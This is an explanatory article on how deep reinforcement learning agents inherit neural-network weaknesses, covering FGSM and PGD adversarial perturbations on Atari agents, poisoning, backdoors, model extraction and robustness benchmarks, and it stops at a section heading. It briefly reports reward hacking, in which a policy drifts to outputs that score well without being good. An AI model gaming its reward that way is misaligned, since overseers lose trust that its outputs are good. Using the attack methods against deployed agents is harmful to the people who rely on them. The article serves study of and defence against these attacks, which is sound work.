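# Security weaknesses that deep reinforcement learning inherits from neural networks

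## Where neural networks sit in a reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called the agent, observes an environment, acts in it and receives numerical rewards. A training algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. Deep reinforcement learning puts neural networks inside the agent. In an early success, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained one network design on seven Atari 2600 video games, using only the screen, the score and the list of legal actions (*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2013). It outperformed earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three. Engineers have since applied the approach to robots, driving and language model training.

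An attacker can make a neural network that classifies images mislabel a picture with a change too small for a person to notice. Attackers can also copy a network from its answers, plant hidden behaviour in it during training, or work out which records it was trained on. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π∗s*, argued that deep reinforcement learning "inherits" these problems and adds others of its own. Judging that claim requires knowing where an agent uses neural networks and what each one does.

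### The decision problem

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P (the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′), a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

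For an agent playing Pong, the Atari version of table tennis, the state is the part of the game's memory that affects play, which includes the positions of the paddles and ball, the ball's speed, and the score. The actions are joystick moves, and the transitions follow the game's physics. The reward is +1 when the opponent misses the ball, −1 when the agent misses it, and 0 at every other step. A game ends when one side reaches 21 points, so the total reward is between −21 and +21.

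The agent never receives the state itself. It receives pictures. Mnih and colleagues converted each 210×160 colour frame to greyscale, shrank it, cropped it to 84×84 pixels and stacked the last four frames into one input. A single frame shows where the ball is but not where it is heading, and four in a row show both. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the more general model for such cases, the partially observable MDP, which keeps the true state and the observation apart. The distinction matters a good deal for security. Someone who tampers with the picture has not moved the ball, and the agent will play against a ball that isn't there. (The state-adversarial MDP, a decision process in which an attacker alters what the agent observes but not the true state, formalises this situation.)

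What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the discounted sum of rewards from now to the end of the episode:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a point that the agent wins 60 steps from now adds 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55, to the present return. The policy, π, is the rule that maps an observation to an action or to probabilities over actions. The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible afterwards. Q-values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

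Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

The Q-value of an action in a given state is its immediate reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. An agent that had every Q-value would need no further planning, because it could look up its current state and take the action with the highest Q-value.

For a small enough problem, a program can do exactly that with a table that has one row per state and one column per action. Pong has too many possible inputs for this. Four frames of 84×84 pixels make 28,224 numbers. If each can represent 256 shades of grey, the number of possible inputs has roughly 68,000 digits. Nearly all of those inputs look like static and never occur in a game, but the ones that do occur are still far too many for a table. Worse, what the agent learns in one row has no effect on any other, so a ball one pixel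 higher is an entirely new situation. Mnih and colleagues call the approach "totally impractical". A programmer could shrink the problem by giving the agent the coordinates of the ball and paddles, and most earlier work did rely on such hand-made features, but then a person, rather than the agent, has worked out how to get the useful information from the image.

A neural network replaces the table with a formula. The network that Mnih and colleagues describe has about 680,000 adjustable weights, based on the layer sizes they report, and it computes every Q-value from that same set. Similar pictures therefore tend to get similar values, which lets the agent play positions it has never seen. The formula also makes the agent open to attack, because anyone who has the weights can calculate how much the output changes with each pixel. The gradient attack on image classifiers starts from that calculation.

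### The networks and how they train

The deep Q-network (DQN) agent that Mnih and colleagues built uses a single network to encode images, estimate values and select actions. The first two layers form the image encoder, which slides small learned filters across the frames and responds to local patterns. A layer of 256 units follows, and then one output per legal action, which is the network's estimate of that action's Q-value. The agent takes the action with the largest estimate, so the value estimates determine its policy.

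During training, the agent explores by sometimes acting at random. Every action is random at the very start, and one in ten is random after the first million frames. The agent stores each step (observation, action, reward, next observation) in a replay memory that holds the latest million frames. The algorithm repeatedly draws 32 stored steps at random, computes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for each as a target, and adjusts the weights to bring Q(s, a) closer to it. Errors can compound because the target contains the network's own estimates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the 2015 version of DQN, which computes its targets with a frozen copy of the network that it refreshes periodically.

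Actor-critic methods divide the work between an actor, which outputs probabilities over actions, and a critic, which estimates V(s), the return to expect from the current state. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known of these methods, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps, then estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. In the simplest case this is r + γV(s′) − V(s). Training makes several passes through the same data, raising the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowering that of the rest. A clip removes the incentive for large changes. For example, if the policy chose "up" with probability 0.30 and it turned out well, a 20% clip removes any benefit from raising that probability past 0.36.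 PPO's performance depended heavily on the clip. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best run 1, it averaged 0.82 with the clip and −0.39 without it.

The actor and critic may share their early layers or be separate networks. In either case, the critic's estimates are not used after training, because the actor alone chooses the actions. An attacker who feeds false images to a trained PPO agent therefore has to change the actor's output. With DQN, the attacker has to change the value estimates, because the agent chooses its actions from those alone.

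Pong comes with a score, but plenty of tasks don't. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the score with another deep network, a reward model. People watched pairs of clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one they preferred. The reward model assigns a predicted reward to each step, and its training fits this rule to the human choices:

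P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σr̂₁) / (exp(Σr̂₁) + exp(Σr̂₂))

where Σr̂ is the sum of predicted rewards over a clip. If the first clip's sum is higher by 1, the model puts the chance that a person prefers it at 73%. The policy meanwhile trains on the predicted rewards. For Atari games the reward model works from the last four observations, so it is an image-reading network much like the policy. Anyone who can tamper with the human choices can shift what the agent is trying to achieve.

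Some agents also learn a model of the environment. DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues presented in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), trains a world model to predict what will happen next. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) lists six networks in the world model: an encoder that compresses each observation, a sequence model that retains information from earlier steps, a predictor of the next compressed state, a predictor of reward, a predictor of whether the episode continues, and a decoder that reconstructs the observation. An actor and a critic then train entirely on trajectories that the world model generates. As *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) notes, this policy trains on compressed states rather than pixels. This gives it little protection during play, because the encoder still computes those states from the frames.

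Language models fit the same scheme. The state is the question plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the language model itself. PPO works here, but its critic is typically another model of about the same size as the policy, and it has to estimate the value of unfinished answers, although the reward usually arrives only at the last token. Shao and colleagues dropped the critic in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In their method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer is scored. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are right and a right answer earns 1, the average is 0.25, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets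 that answer's advantage. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out. A separate penalty keeps the policy close to a reference copy of the model.

DeepSeek-AI used GRPO with 16 answers per question to train the reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In mathematics and code, fixed rules set the reward by checking whether the final answer matched, whether the program passed its tests and whether the output had the right format. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The developers avoided neural reward models for these tasks because, in their experience, large-scale training leads to reward hacking, in which the policy drifts towards outputs that score well without being good. This resembles an attack on the reward model, but without an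 attacker. No rule can check answers for helpfulness or safety, so the developers trained reward models for both, using 66,000 preference pairs for helpfulness and 106,000 labelled prompts for safety. GRPO with only rule-based rewards can train a language model without a critic or a reward model, in which case the policy, a very large network, is the only one that the reward optimisation trains.

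### What the attacker knows and wants

Security differs from ordinary safety in that someone is trying to cause the failure. Behzadan and Munir describe a driving agent with a provably safe policy that still collides because an attacker has altered its sensor input.

A white-box attacker can read the network's parameters. A black-box attacker can only observe its behaviour or send it queries, but black-box attackers vary in how much else they know. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) describes two black-box settings. In the first, the attacker knows the training algorithm and the network's design but not its random initial weights. In the second, the attacker does not know the algorithm either. Both settings give the attacker access to the training environment, which is easy to arrange for Pong and much harder for a company's private simulator.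 Behzadan and Munir therefore treat knowledge of the environment separately from knowledge of the agent. An attacker who knows Pong's physics and can watch every move can predict the game several steps ahead and plan a sequence of interventions. Behzadan and Munir also limit how much the attacker may alter, for instance by capping the number of pixels changed per frame or allowing changes to only one frame in every so many.

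During training, an attacker can change what the agent learns by tampering with observations, rewards or the replay memory. After training, the agent's weights stay fixed, and the attacker either manipulates its inputs or observes its behavior.

Behzadan and Munir classify attackers' aims using the standard division in computer security. An attack on integrity makes the agent behave in ways its designer did not intend. An attack on confidentiality extracts the policy, the reward function or the training data, which the owner wants to keep secret. An attack on availability stops the agent from learning or acting when needed, often by corrupting its inputs.

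### What counts as inherited

An inherited weakness is a class of attack first shown on neural networks outside reinforcement learning that also works on agents built from them. Behzadan and Munir expect such weaknesses because a DQN policy and an image classifier have essentially the same form. Each takes in an image, outputs a list of numbers, and selects the action or class with the largest number. Wu and colleagues similarly reason that policy networks share the sensitivity of the deep networks they consist of.

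The resemblance between agents and classifiers suggests that they share weaknesses but does not prove it, and Huang and colleagues gave good reasons for doubt before running their experiments. Unlike a classifier, which learns from a fixed set of examples, an agent gathers its own, so the training algorithm and even the random starting weights affect which situations it meets. Two agents that play Pong equally well might rely on quite different features of the screen. Some training algorithms might then produce policies that resist attack, and an attack built on one agent might fail on another. Each class of attack therefore needs to be tested separately on agents.

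The definition is also based on where researchers first demonstrated an attack, which doesn't establish whether the neural network is to blame. False rewards, for example, would mislead an agent that uses a table of values too. Only a comparison with agents that lack a neural network can show whether the network causes a weakness.

Wu and colleagues sort the classic attacks on neural networks into evasion, poisoning, extraction and backdoors. Behzadan and Munir add attacks on the privacy of training data. Mapped onto the parts of an agent, they look like this:

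| Attack class | What the attacker does | Part of the agent | When | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion (adversarial examples) | Changes an input slightly and on purpose | Image encoder and policy; in DQN, the Q-network | After training | Behaviour |
| Poisoning | Corrupts what the agent trains on | Policy, critic, reward model or world model, through stored experience or human feedback | During training | Behaviour |
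| Backdoor | Plants hidden behaviour that a trigger in the input switches on | Policy | Planted during training, used afterwards | Behaviour |
| Model extraction | Builds a working copy from observed behaviour | Policy | Usually after training | Secrets |
| Membership inference | Decides whether a given record was in the training data | Policy, as a trace of its training | After training | Secrets |
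| Data extraction | Makes the model reproduce training records | Policy, especially a language model | After training | Secrets |

Some attacks do not fit neatly into any row of the table. Behzadan and Munir list the actuator among the agent's exposed parts. An attacker who controls it can swap the chosen action for another, and the agent then learns from the consequences of an action it did not choose. They also point out that exploration keeps changing the agent's training data, so a defender who watches for sudden shifts in that data, as is common with classifiers, will see them even when nobody is attacking.

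## Adversarial examples and how they reach a policy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network give a wrong or harmful output. Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered adversarial examples in image classifiers more than a decade ago. The standard method for making them comes from the weighted sum, which is much simpler than a neural network.

### The attack on a weighted sum

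Suppose a program scores an image by multiplying each pixel's brightness, a number between 0 and 1, by a fixed weight and adding up the results:

g(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An attacker may change every pixel by at most ε and wants to push the score as high as possible. The pixels contribute separately, so the attacker can deal with each one on its own, brightening it by ε if its weight is positive and darkening it by ε if its weight is negative. In symbols, the change is

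η = ε · sign(w)

Each pixel then adds ε|wᵢ| to the score, which is the most that any pixel can add within the limit. The total shift is

w·η = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εnm

where m is the average size of a weight. To lower the score instead, the attacker reverses every sign.

The shift grows with n, the number of inputs, while the change to any single pixel stays at ε. The Pong agent's input consists of 28,224 numbers, so with ε = 0.001 the shift is about 28 times the average weight. Turning one typical pixel from black to white moves the score by one average weight, so changing every pixel by 0.001 has the same effect as turning about 28 typical pixels from black to white. Nobody could see a change of 0.001, which is about a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image (1/255, or about 0.004).

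Random changes shift the output far less because they mostly cancel. If all the weights had the same size and the attacker chose each sign by tossing a coin, the typical shift would be ε√n times that size, or 0.17 times instead of 28 times. Choosing the signs correctly therefore makes the shift 168 times as large.

### From the sum to a network

A network is not a weighted sum. Close to any one image, though, it behaves roughly like one, and the gradient (the list of rates at which the output changes with each pixel) takes the place of the weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

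η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for the image and y for its correct label. J is the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. Training calculates how the loss changes with the parameters and adjusts the parameters to lower it. The attacker holds the parameters fixed and uses the same method to calculate how the loss changes with the pixels, which takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

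Goodfellow and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with ε = 0.25, a large change that still leaves the digits readable. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in these errors. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, another network had an error rate of about 87% with ε = 0.1.

FGSM takes a single step and relies on the gradient at the original image for the whole distance. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the step as

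δₜ = proj( δₜ₋₁ + α · sign(∇J at x + δₜ₋₁) )

The perturbation δ starts at a random point within the limit, and α is the step size. The projection, "proj", brings any pixel whose total change exceeds ε back to the limit. The method is called "descent" because it descends the negative of the loss, which is the same as climbing the loss. Bartoldson and colleagues trained with ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and ten steps. With these settings, a pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the limit within eight steps and stays there. Another pixel may reverse direction as the rest of the image changes, which is impossible in FGSM's single step. Against a true weighted sum, PGD would gain nothing over FGSM, since the gradient would be the same everywhere.

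### Attacking an agent that has no correct label

Huang and colleagues adapted FGSM from classifiers to policies. The formula needs a correct label y, but a frame of Pong does not come with a correct action, so they used the agent's most probable action instead. They assumed that a trained agent plays well, so this action is probably a good one and making it less likely will probably do harm. The loss is the negative logarithm of that action's probability. The attacker needs the network and the current frame, but does not need to know the reward or how the game works.

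This form of FGSM steers the agent away from the action it would have chosen, so when the agent is about to make a mistake, the attack may push it towards a better move. The method also doesn't account for which action the agent takes instead, or whether the choice matters at that moment.

A DQN agent raises a further difficulty. Its policy gives the action with the largest Q-value a probability of 1 and every other action 0. A tiny change in a pixel almost always leaves those ones and zeros exactly as they were. The gradient is therefore zero for nearly every frame, and FGSM has nothing to work with. Huang and colleagues got round this by passing the Q-values through a softmax, which turns them into probabilities that change smoothly:

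p(a) = exp(Q(a)) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(a′))

Suppose the Q-values are 0.9 for moving up, 0.7 for staying put and 0.5 for moving down. The softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, so a small change in any Q-value changes the loss. Only the attacker's calculation uses the softmax. The agent still takes the action with the largest Q-value, so the attack succeeds once the value of moving up falls below one of the others, and the gap between moving up and staying put is only 0.2.

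### Three budgets

The limit of ε per pixel is one way to bound a perturbation. Mathematicians call it a limit on the ℓ∞ norm, the size of the largest single change. Huang and colleagues also tried the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images, and the ℓ1 norm, the total of all the changes. To compare the three, they gave each the size that a uniform change of ε in every pixel would have under that norm. For the Pong agent with ε = 0.001, the budgets are:

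| Norm | What it limits | Budget | What the attacker does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | The largest change to any pixel | ε = 0.001 | Changes every pixel by the full amount |
| ℓ2 | The square root of the sum of squared changes | ε√n = 0.168 | Changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient |
| ℓ1 | The sum of the sizes of all changes | εn = 28.2 | Drives the few pixels with the largest gradients to black or white |

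The ℓ1 attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on a few dozen pixels. In one Pong frame, the best ℓ1 change added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball and lost the point. A person would notice such a change, but not one made by the ℓ∞ attack.

However, the budgets do not allow the same range of changes. Every change within the ℓ∞ budget also fits within the ℓ2 budget, and every change within the ℓ2 budget fits within the ℓ1 budget, but the reverse does not hold. An ℓ1 attacker therefore has many more options than an ℓ∞ attacker at the same ε, which would partly explain an experiment's finding that ℓ1 attacks are the most damaging.

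### What happened to the Atari agents

Huang and colleagues tested the attacks on four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained agents with DQN and with two methods that learn action probabilities directly, A3C and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). A3C is an actor-critic method that runs several copies of the agent in parallel, and TRPO limits how far the policy can move in each update. All the agents used the same network design, so differences between them could not come from the number or size of the layers.

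For each game and training method, the researchers trained five policies from different random starting weights. They kept up to three that scored within 80% of the best. For some combinations, such as A3C on Seaquest, only one policy qualified. They then ran each policy for ten episodes while a white-box attacker altered its input, and averaged the undiscounted returns.

Every combination of game and training method proved vulnerable. In many cases an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more. Rounding the frames to 8 bits erases changes this small, so the attacker must be able to alter the numbers after rounding, just before they enter the network. That is a strong assumption for an agent that sees through a camera. ℓ1 attacks did the most damage at any given ε.

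DQN agents were the most susceptible, especially to ℓ∞ attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. One possible reason is that a DQN agent switches completely to another action once that action's value is even slightly higher, while an agent that samples its actions from a probability distribution changes its behaviour more gradually. The experiment did not isolate this effect. Because it used at most three policies per combination, the ranking of the methods is much less certain than the finding that all of them failed.

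The researchers had been unsure whether attacks on classifiers would carry over to agents. Their 2017 results showed that they did in these games, whichever of the three methods was used to train the agent. Perturbations computed on a different policy still did harm, though less.

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, compared FGSM with random noise on an A3C agent playing Pong from 42 × 42 frames. They drew the noise for each pixel uniformly between 0 and a maximum β. Noise with β up to 0.02 made little difference, but noise with β of 0.05 or more badly damaged the agent's play. FGSM succeeded with an ε of only 0.001, which suggests that the agent was not simply fragile to any disturbance.

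The noise averages half of β, so the agent coped with random changes averaging ten times the size of the FGSM perturbation and broke down when they averaged 25 times its size. Kos and Song describe FGSM's advantage as "an order of magnitude" in one passage and "orders of magnitude" in another, and these settings fit the first better. Their noise only brightens pixels, so some of the damage at 0.05 may come from the added brightness across the frame rather than the scrambling. Noise that brightened and darkened pixels equally might have been even weaker.

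Goodfellow and colleagues had seen the same contrast when they tested random noise as a defence. They trained a digit classifier on images with noise that randomly added or subtracted the full ε at each pixel. FGSM still fooled it 86.2% of the time, only slightly less than the 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Random noise almost never points in the harmful direction, so training on it gives little protection against the attack.

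### Why networks have this weakness

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the near-linearity of neural networks. Engineers build networks from parts that behave linearly because such networks are easier to train. The most common part, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If the whole network behaves much like a weighted sum, many small changes to its input can add up to a large change in its output.

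Two pieces of evidence favour this account. FGSM assumes that the network is locally linear, and its attacks succeed. Linear models are also vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, which is a weighted sum followed by a fixed curve, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits altered with ε = 0.25. The weakness therefore doesn't require depth or even a neural network. An agent that chose its moves from a weighted sum of thousands of pixels would presumably have it too.

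A direct measurement provides evidence against the linear explanation. A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Within one region of possible images, it is exactly a weighted sum, and the weights change at the region's border. Huang and colleagues attributed FGSM's success to these regions often being surprisingly large. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly where the regions begin and end along the line from an image to its FGSM version. The two images lay in different regions, and the line between them crossed more borders than a line in a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation.

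That is probably too strong. The weights could change a little at each border and still point in much the same direction overall, in which case the original gradient would remain a useful guide. The measurement does rule out a single weighted sum that covers the whole distance. Kos and Song found something similar when they mapped their Pong agent's preferred action across a flat slice through the space of possible frames, with one axis in the FGSM direction and the other in a random direction. The map was broken into small fragments, even after they merged the buttons that have the same effect.

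A competing explanation attributes adversarial examples to the training data. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) summarises this proposal, which Ilyas and colleagues made in 2019. They argued that images contain patterns that help to predict the label but that a small perturbation can erase or reverse. Training a network only for accuracy encourages it to use these patterns. On this view, the network has learned something true about the data, and the attacker exploits the fact that people do not rely on the same patterns.

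*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* tested the idea on artificial data in which the researchers decided in advance which features were fragile. Networks trained to resist attack dropped exactly those features and kept the others. The idea also implies that resistance should reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary images, because the network has to give up useful patterns, and robust classifiers are indeed less accurate on such images. Using artificial data let the researchers check which fragile features were dropped, but the same check isn't possible on real photographs, let alone the frames of a video game, because nobody can list their fragile features.

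A third line of work links adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features must share neurons. For example, a layer of two neurons can store three features as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Strengthening one feature by 1 then lowers the reading of each of the others by 0.5, even if they are unrelated. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that an attacker can change a target feature by slightly changing many unrelated features that share neurons with it, which would explain why adversarial perturbations look like meaningless noise. The paper argues that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and possibly the main one. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) finds that superposition is enough to make a network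 vulnerable, but that networks can also be vulnerable without it.

The fragile-feature and superposition accounts can both be right. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, robust training makes the network drop its fragile features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation of adversarial examples in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They take all the images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence and estimate how many independent directions, or dimensions, that set spans. CIFAR-10 images consist of 3,072 numbers, and an ordinary network's set of confident "cats" spans about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of a class span roughly 10 or 20, depending on the method of estimation. A set that spans nearly every dimension passes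 close to every point in the space, so a picture of a dog is always close to an image that the network would confidently call a cat.

They found the members of each set by starting from random static and adjusting it until the network became confident. The estimate therefore mostly describes the network's behaviour on images that look like noise, which are absent from its training data. But the idea also implies that networks with lower-dimensional sets should be harder to attack on real images, and Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern in the 18 networks they checked. This is a correlation, so robust training might shrink the sets as a side effect rather than work by shrinking them. Even the most robust network had sets far larger than those of real images.

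*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* says that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted, and the evidence supports this. The disagreement matters for agents because the explanations place the cause in different parts of the system. If the cause is fragile patterns in the data, any learner good enough to find them will inherit the vulnerability, whatever its design. If the cause is superposition, a network with more room for its features might avoid some of the vulnerability.

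### How robust image classifiers are now

If engineers could build a classifier that small perturbations did not fool, they could use the same methods for the part of an agent that processes images. The usual measure of progress is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly however an attacker alters them within the budget. Nobody can try every alteration, so testers run a set of strong attacks and count the images that the network still classifies correctly under all of them. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since an undiscovered attack might fool the network on more images.

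RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures how well image classifiers withstand adversarial examples using AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, a standard network classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and 0% of attacked ones. A 2018 network trained on PGD examples classified 44.04% of attacked images correctly. The best figure had risen to 65.87% by October 2020, and Bartoldson and colleagues reported 74% in 2024.

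In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed the leaderboard in July 2026, when its newest entry dated from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 network scored 75.28% under attack and 93.6% without one. The network misclassifies some images even without an attack, so the attack accounts for about 18 percentage points of the errors. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in a thousand classes, the leading network scored 62.12% under attack with a limit of 4/255.

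Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reached a higher ImageNet accuracy of 71.0% under AutoAttack at the same limit. They did this by training a network with a billion parameters on about a billion images, whereas the largest earlier robust models had around 200 million parameters. Despite the large gain in accuracy, the network still misclassified more than a quarter of the attacked images.

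Robustness also reduces accuracy when nobody is attacking. Bunzel compared robust ImageNet networks with ordinary networks of the same design and found that the robust ones were, on average, 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. For CIFAR-10 the average gap was 7.6 points, although many of those comparisons had to use a similar design rather than an identical one.

More computing power is unlikely to close the remaining gap in robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of networks of many sizes and projected that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

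These tests allow far larger perturbations than the Atari experiments used. The limit of 8/255, about 0.031, is roughly 31 times the ε of 0.001 that halved many agents' scores. A method that protects only three-quarters of images at the larger size could do considerably better at the smaller one, so the leaderboard does not rule out protecting agents. Still, it shows that the underlying problem remains unsolved after more than ten years of work, even for classifiers that sort small pictures into ten categories.

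Part of the remaining gap may come from the altered images rather than from flaws in the networks. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy under such attacks is also about 90%. In the other 10% of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted, so giving that label should hardly count as correct. The fake ball in Pong is a borderline case of the same kind, because a person who saw two balls on the screen might well chase the wrong one.

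## From one wrong action to a failed episode

An attack on a classifier succeeds as soon as the label changes, but changing one of an agent's actions may not make the episode fail, because the agent then receives a new observation and can act again. In Pong, an agent that moves its paddle the wrong way while the ball is at the far end of the screen usually has time to move back. If it makes the same mistake just before the ball arrives, it loses the point.

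### A corridor with one junction

Suppose an agent walks down a corridor for 20 steps and chooses the left or right side at each step. At step 12, the corridor forks. The left branch leads to an exit with a reward of 1, and the right branch leads to a dead end with no reward. At the other 19 steps, both sides lead to the same place. A trained agent goes left at the fork and always collects the reward.

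The share of actions that an attack changes, the closest equivalent of a classifier's error rate, is a poor measure of harm. Flipping the agent's action at one random step hits the fork 1 time in 20, for an average loss of 0.05, while an attacker who knows where the fork is succeeds every time. Flipping ten randomly chosen actions would still fail half the time, and flipping all 19 harmless ones would cause no loss.

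Other mistakes do some harm without making the episode fail. If a path led from the dead end back to the fork and the agent had time to take it, a ten-step detour would delay the reward and, with a discount factor of 0.99, reduce its value by about 10%. The harm from one wrong action is the difference between the Q-value of the best action and that of the action the agent took. In the corridor, this difference is zero at 19 steps and large at the fork.

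But a Q-value gives the expected return only if the agent plays as well as possible afterwards. An attacker who is still present can attack again as the agent returns to the fork, and prevent it from ever correcting a mistake that looked repairable.

### How errors compound

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi et al., 2026) describes perturbations as cascading through a trajectory and compounding over time. Its example is a narrow bridge. On open ground, many neighbouring states have similar futures, so the agent can still recover even if an attacker removes nearly all the information from the observation. On the bridge, the same corruption makes crossing virtually impossible, even for an agent with unlimited training. A robust agent can avoid the bridge with little loss if there is another route. Otherwise, its success depends on the attack being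 weak.

The damage a slip does depends on the terrain. Suppose an attack gives an agent a 1% chance of slipping at each step. Over 100 steps of open ground, the agent slips once on average and loses perhaps a step or two. On a bridge 100 steps long, where any slip is fatal, its chance of getting across is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Schott and colleagues use this difference to set the strength of an attack separately for each state. Their "α-reward-preserving" attack must leave the agent able to earn at least a fraction α of what the strongest attack would take away:

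Q_attacked(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α [ Q_clean(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a) ]

Each Q-value here assumes the best policy against the given attack. If an action is worth 100 without an attack and 20 under the strongest one, setting α = 0.3 means the attack must leave it worth at least 44. The rule allows large perturbations on open ground but only small ones on the bridge. Schott and colleagues designed it for training, where an agent that can never succeed learns nothing. A real attacker with a limited number of perturbations would instead save them for the bridge.

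### The state-adversarial MDP

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard formal model of this problem, the state-adversarial MDP. It adds to an ordinary MDP a set B(s) of false observations that an attacker may show the agent in state s, and the attacker's rule ν for choosing one of them. For a Pong agent under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, B(s) contains every input within ε of the true frames. The agent sees ν(s) and acts on it, but the environment transitions from the real state s.

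For a fixed policy and a fixed attack, the value of a state obeys a Bellman equation:

Vν(s) = Σₐ π(a | ν(s)) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γVν(s′) ]

This differs from the usual equation for a policy's value in only one place. The policy's action probabilities depend on ν(s), while the transitions and rewards still depend on s. To find the value under the worst possible attack, W, the attacker chooses the most damaging observation in each state:

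W(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γW(s′) ]

W appears on both sides, so the equation accounts for everything the attacker will do later. In a small problem, a program can solve the equation by starting from any guess for W and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

Zhang and colleagues work through an example that amounts to three rooms in a ring, where the agent can stay or move on at each step. It receives a reward of 1 for leaving room 1 or for staying in room 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The best policy is to leave room 1 and then stay put, which earns 1 at every step and, with a discount factor of 0.99, has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. An attacker who controls which room the agent sees can show it room 2 when it is in room 1, so it stays, and room 1 when it is in room 2 or 3, so it moves on.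 The policy's value falls from 100 to 0 because none of these actions earns a reward.

An agent that tosses a coin in every room does better under attack. Its value is 50 with or without the attacker, because it acts the same way whatever it observes. An agent that always stays has a value of 100 in rooms 2 and 3 but 0 in room 1. No policy that relies only on the current observation can match the better of these two agents in every room. The example therefore has no single best policy of that kind, whereas an ordinary finite MDP always has one.

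### Why finding the worst attack is a reinforcement learning problem

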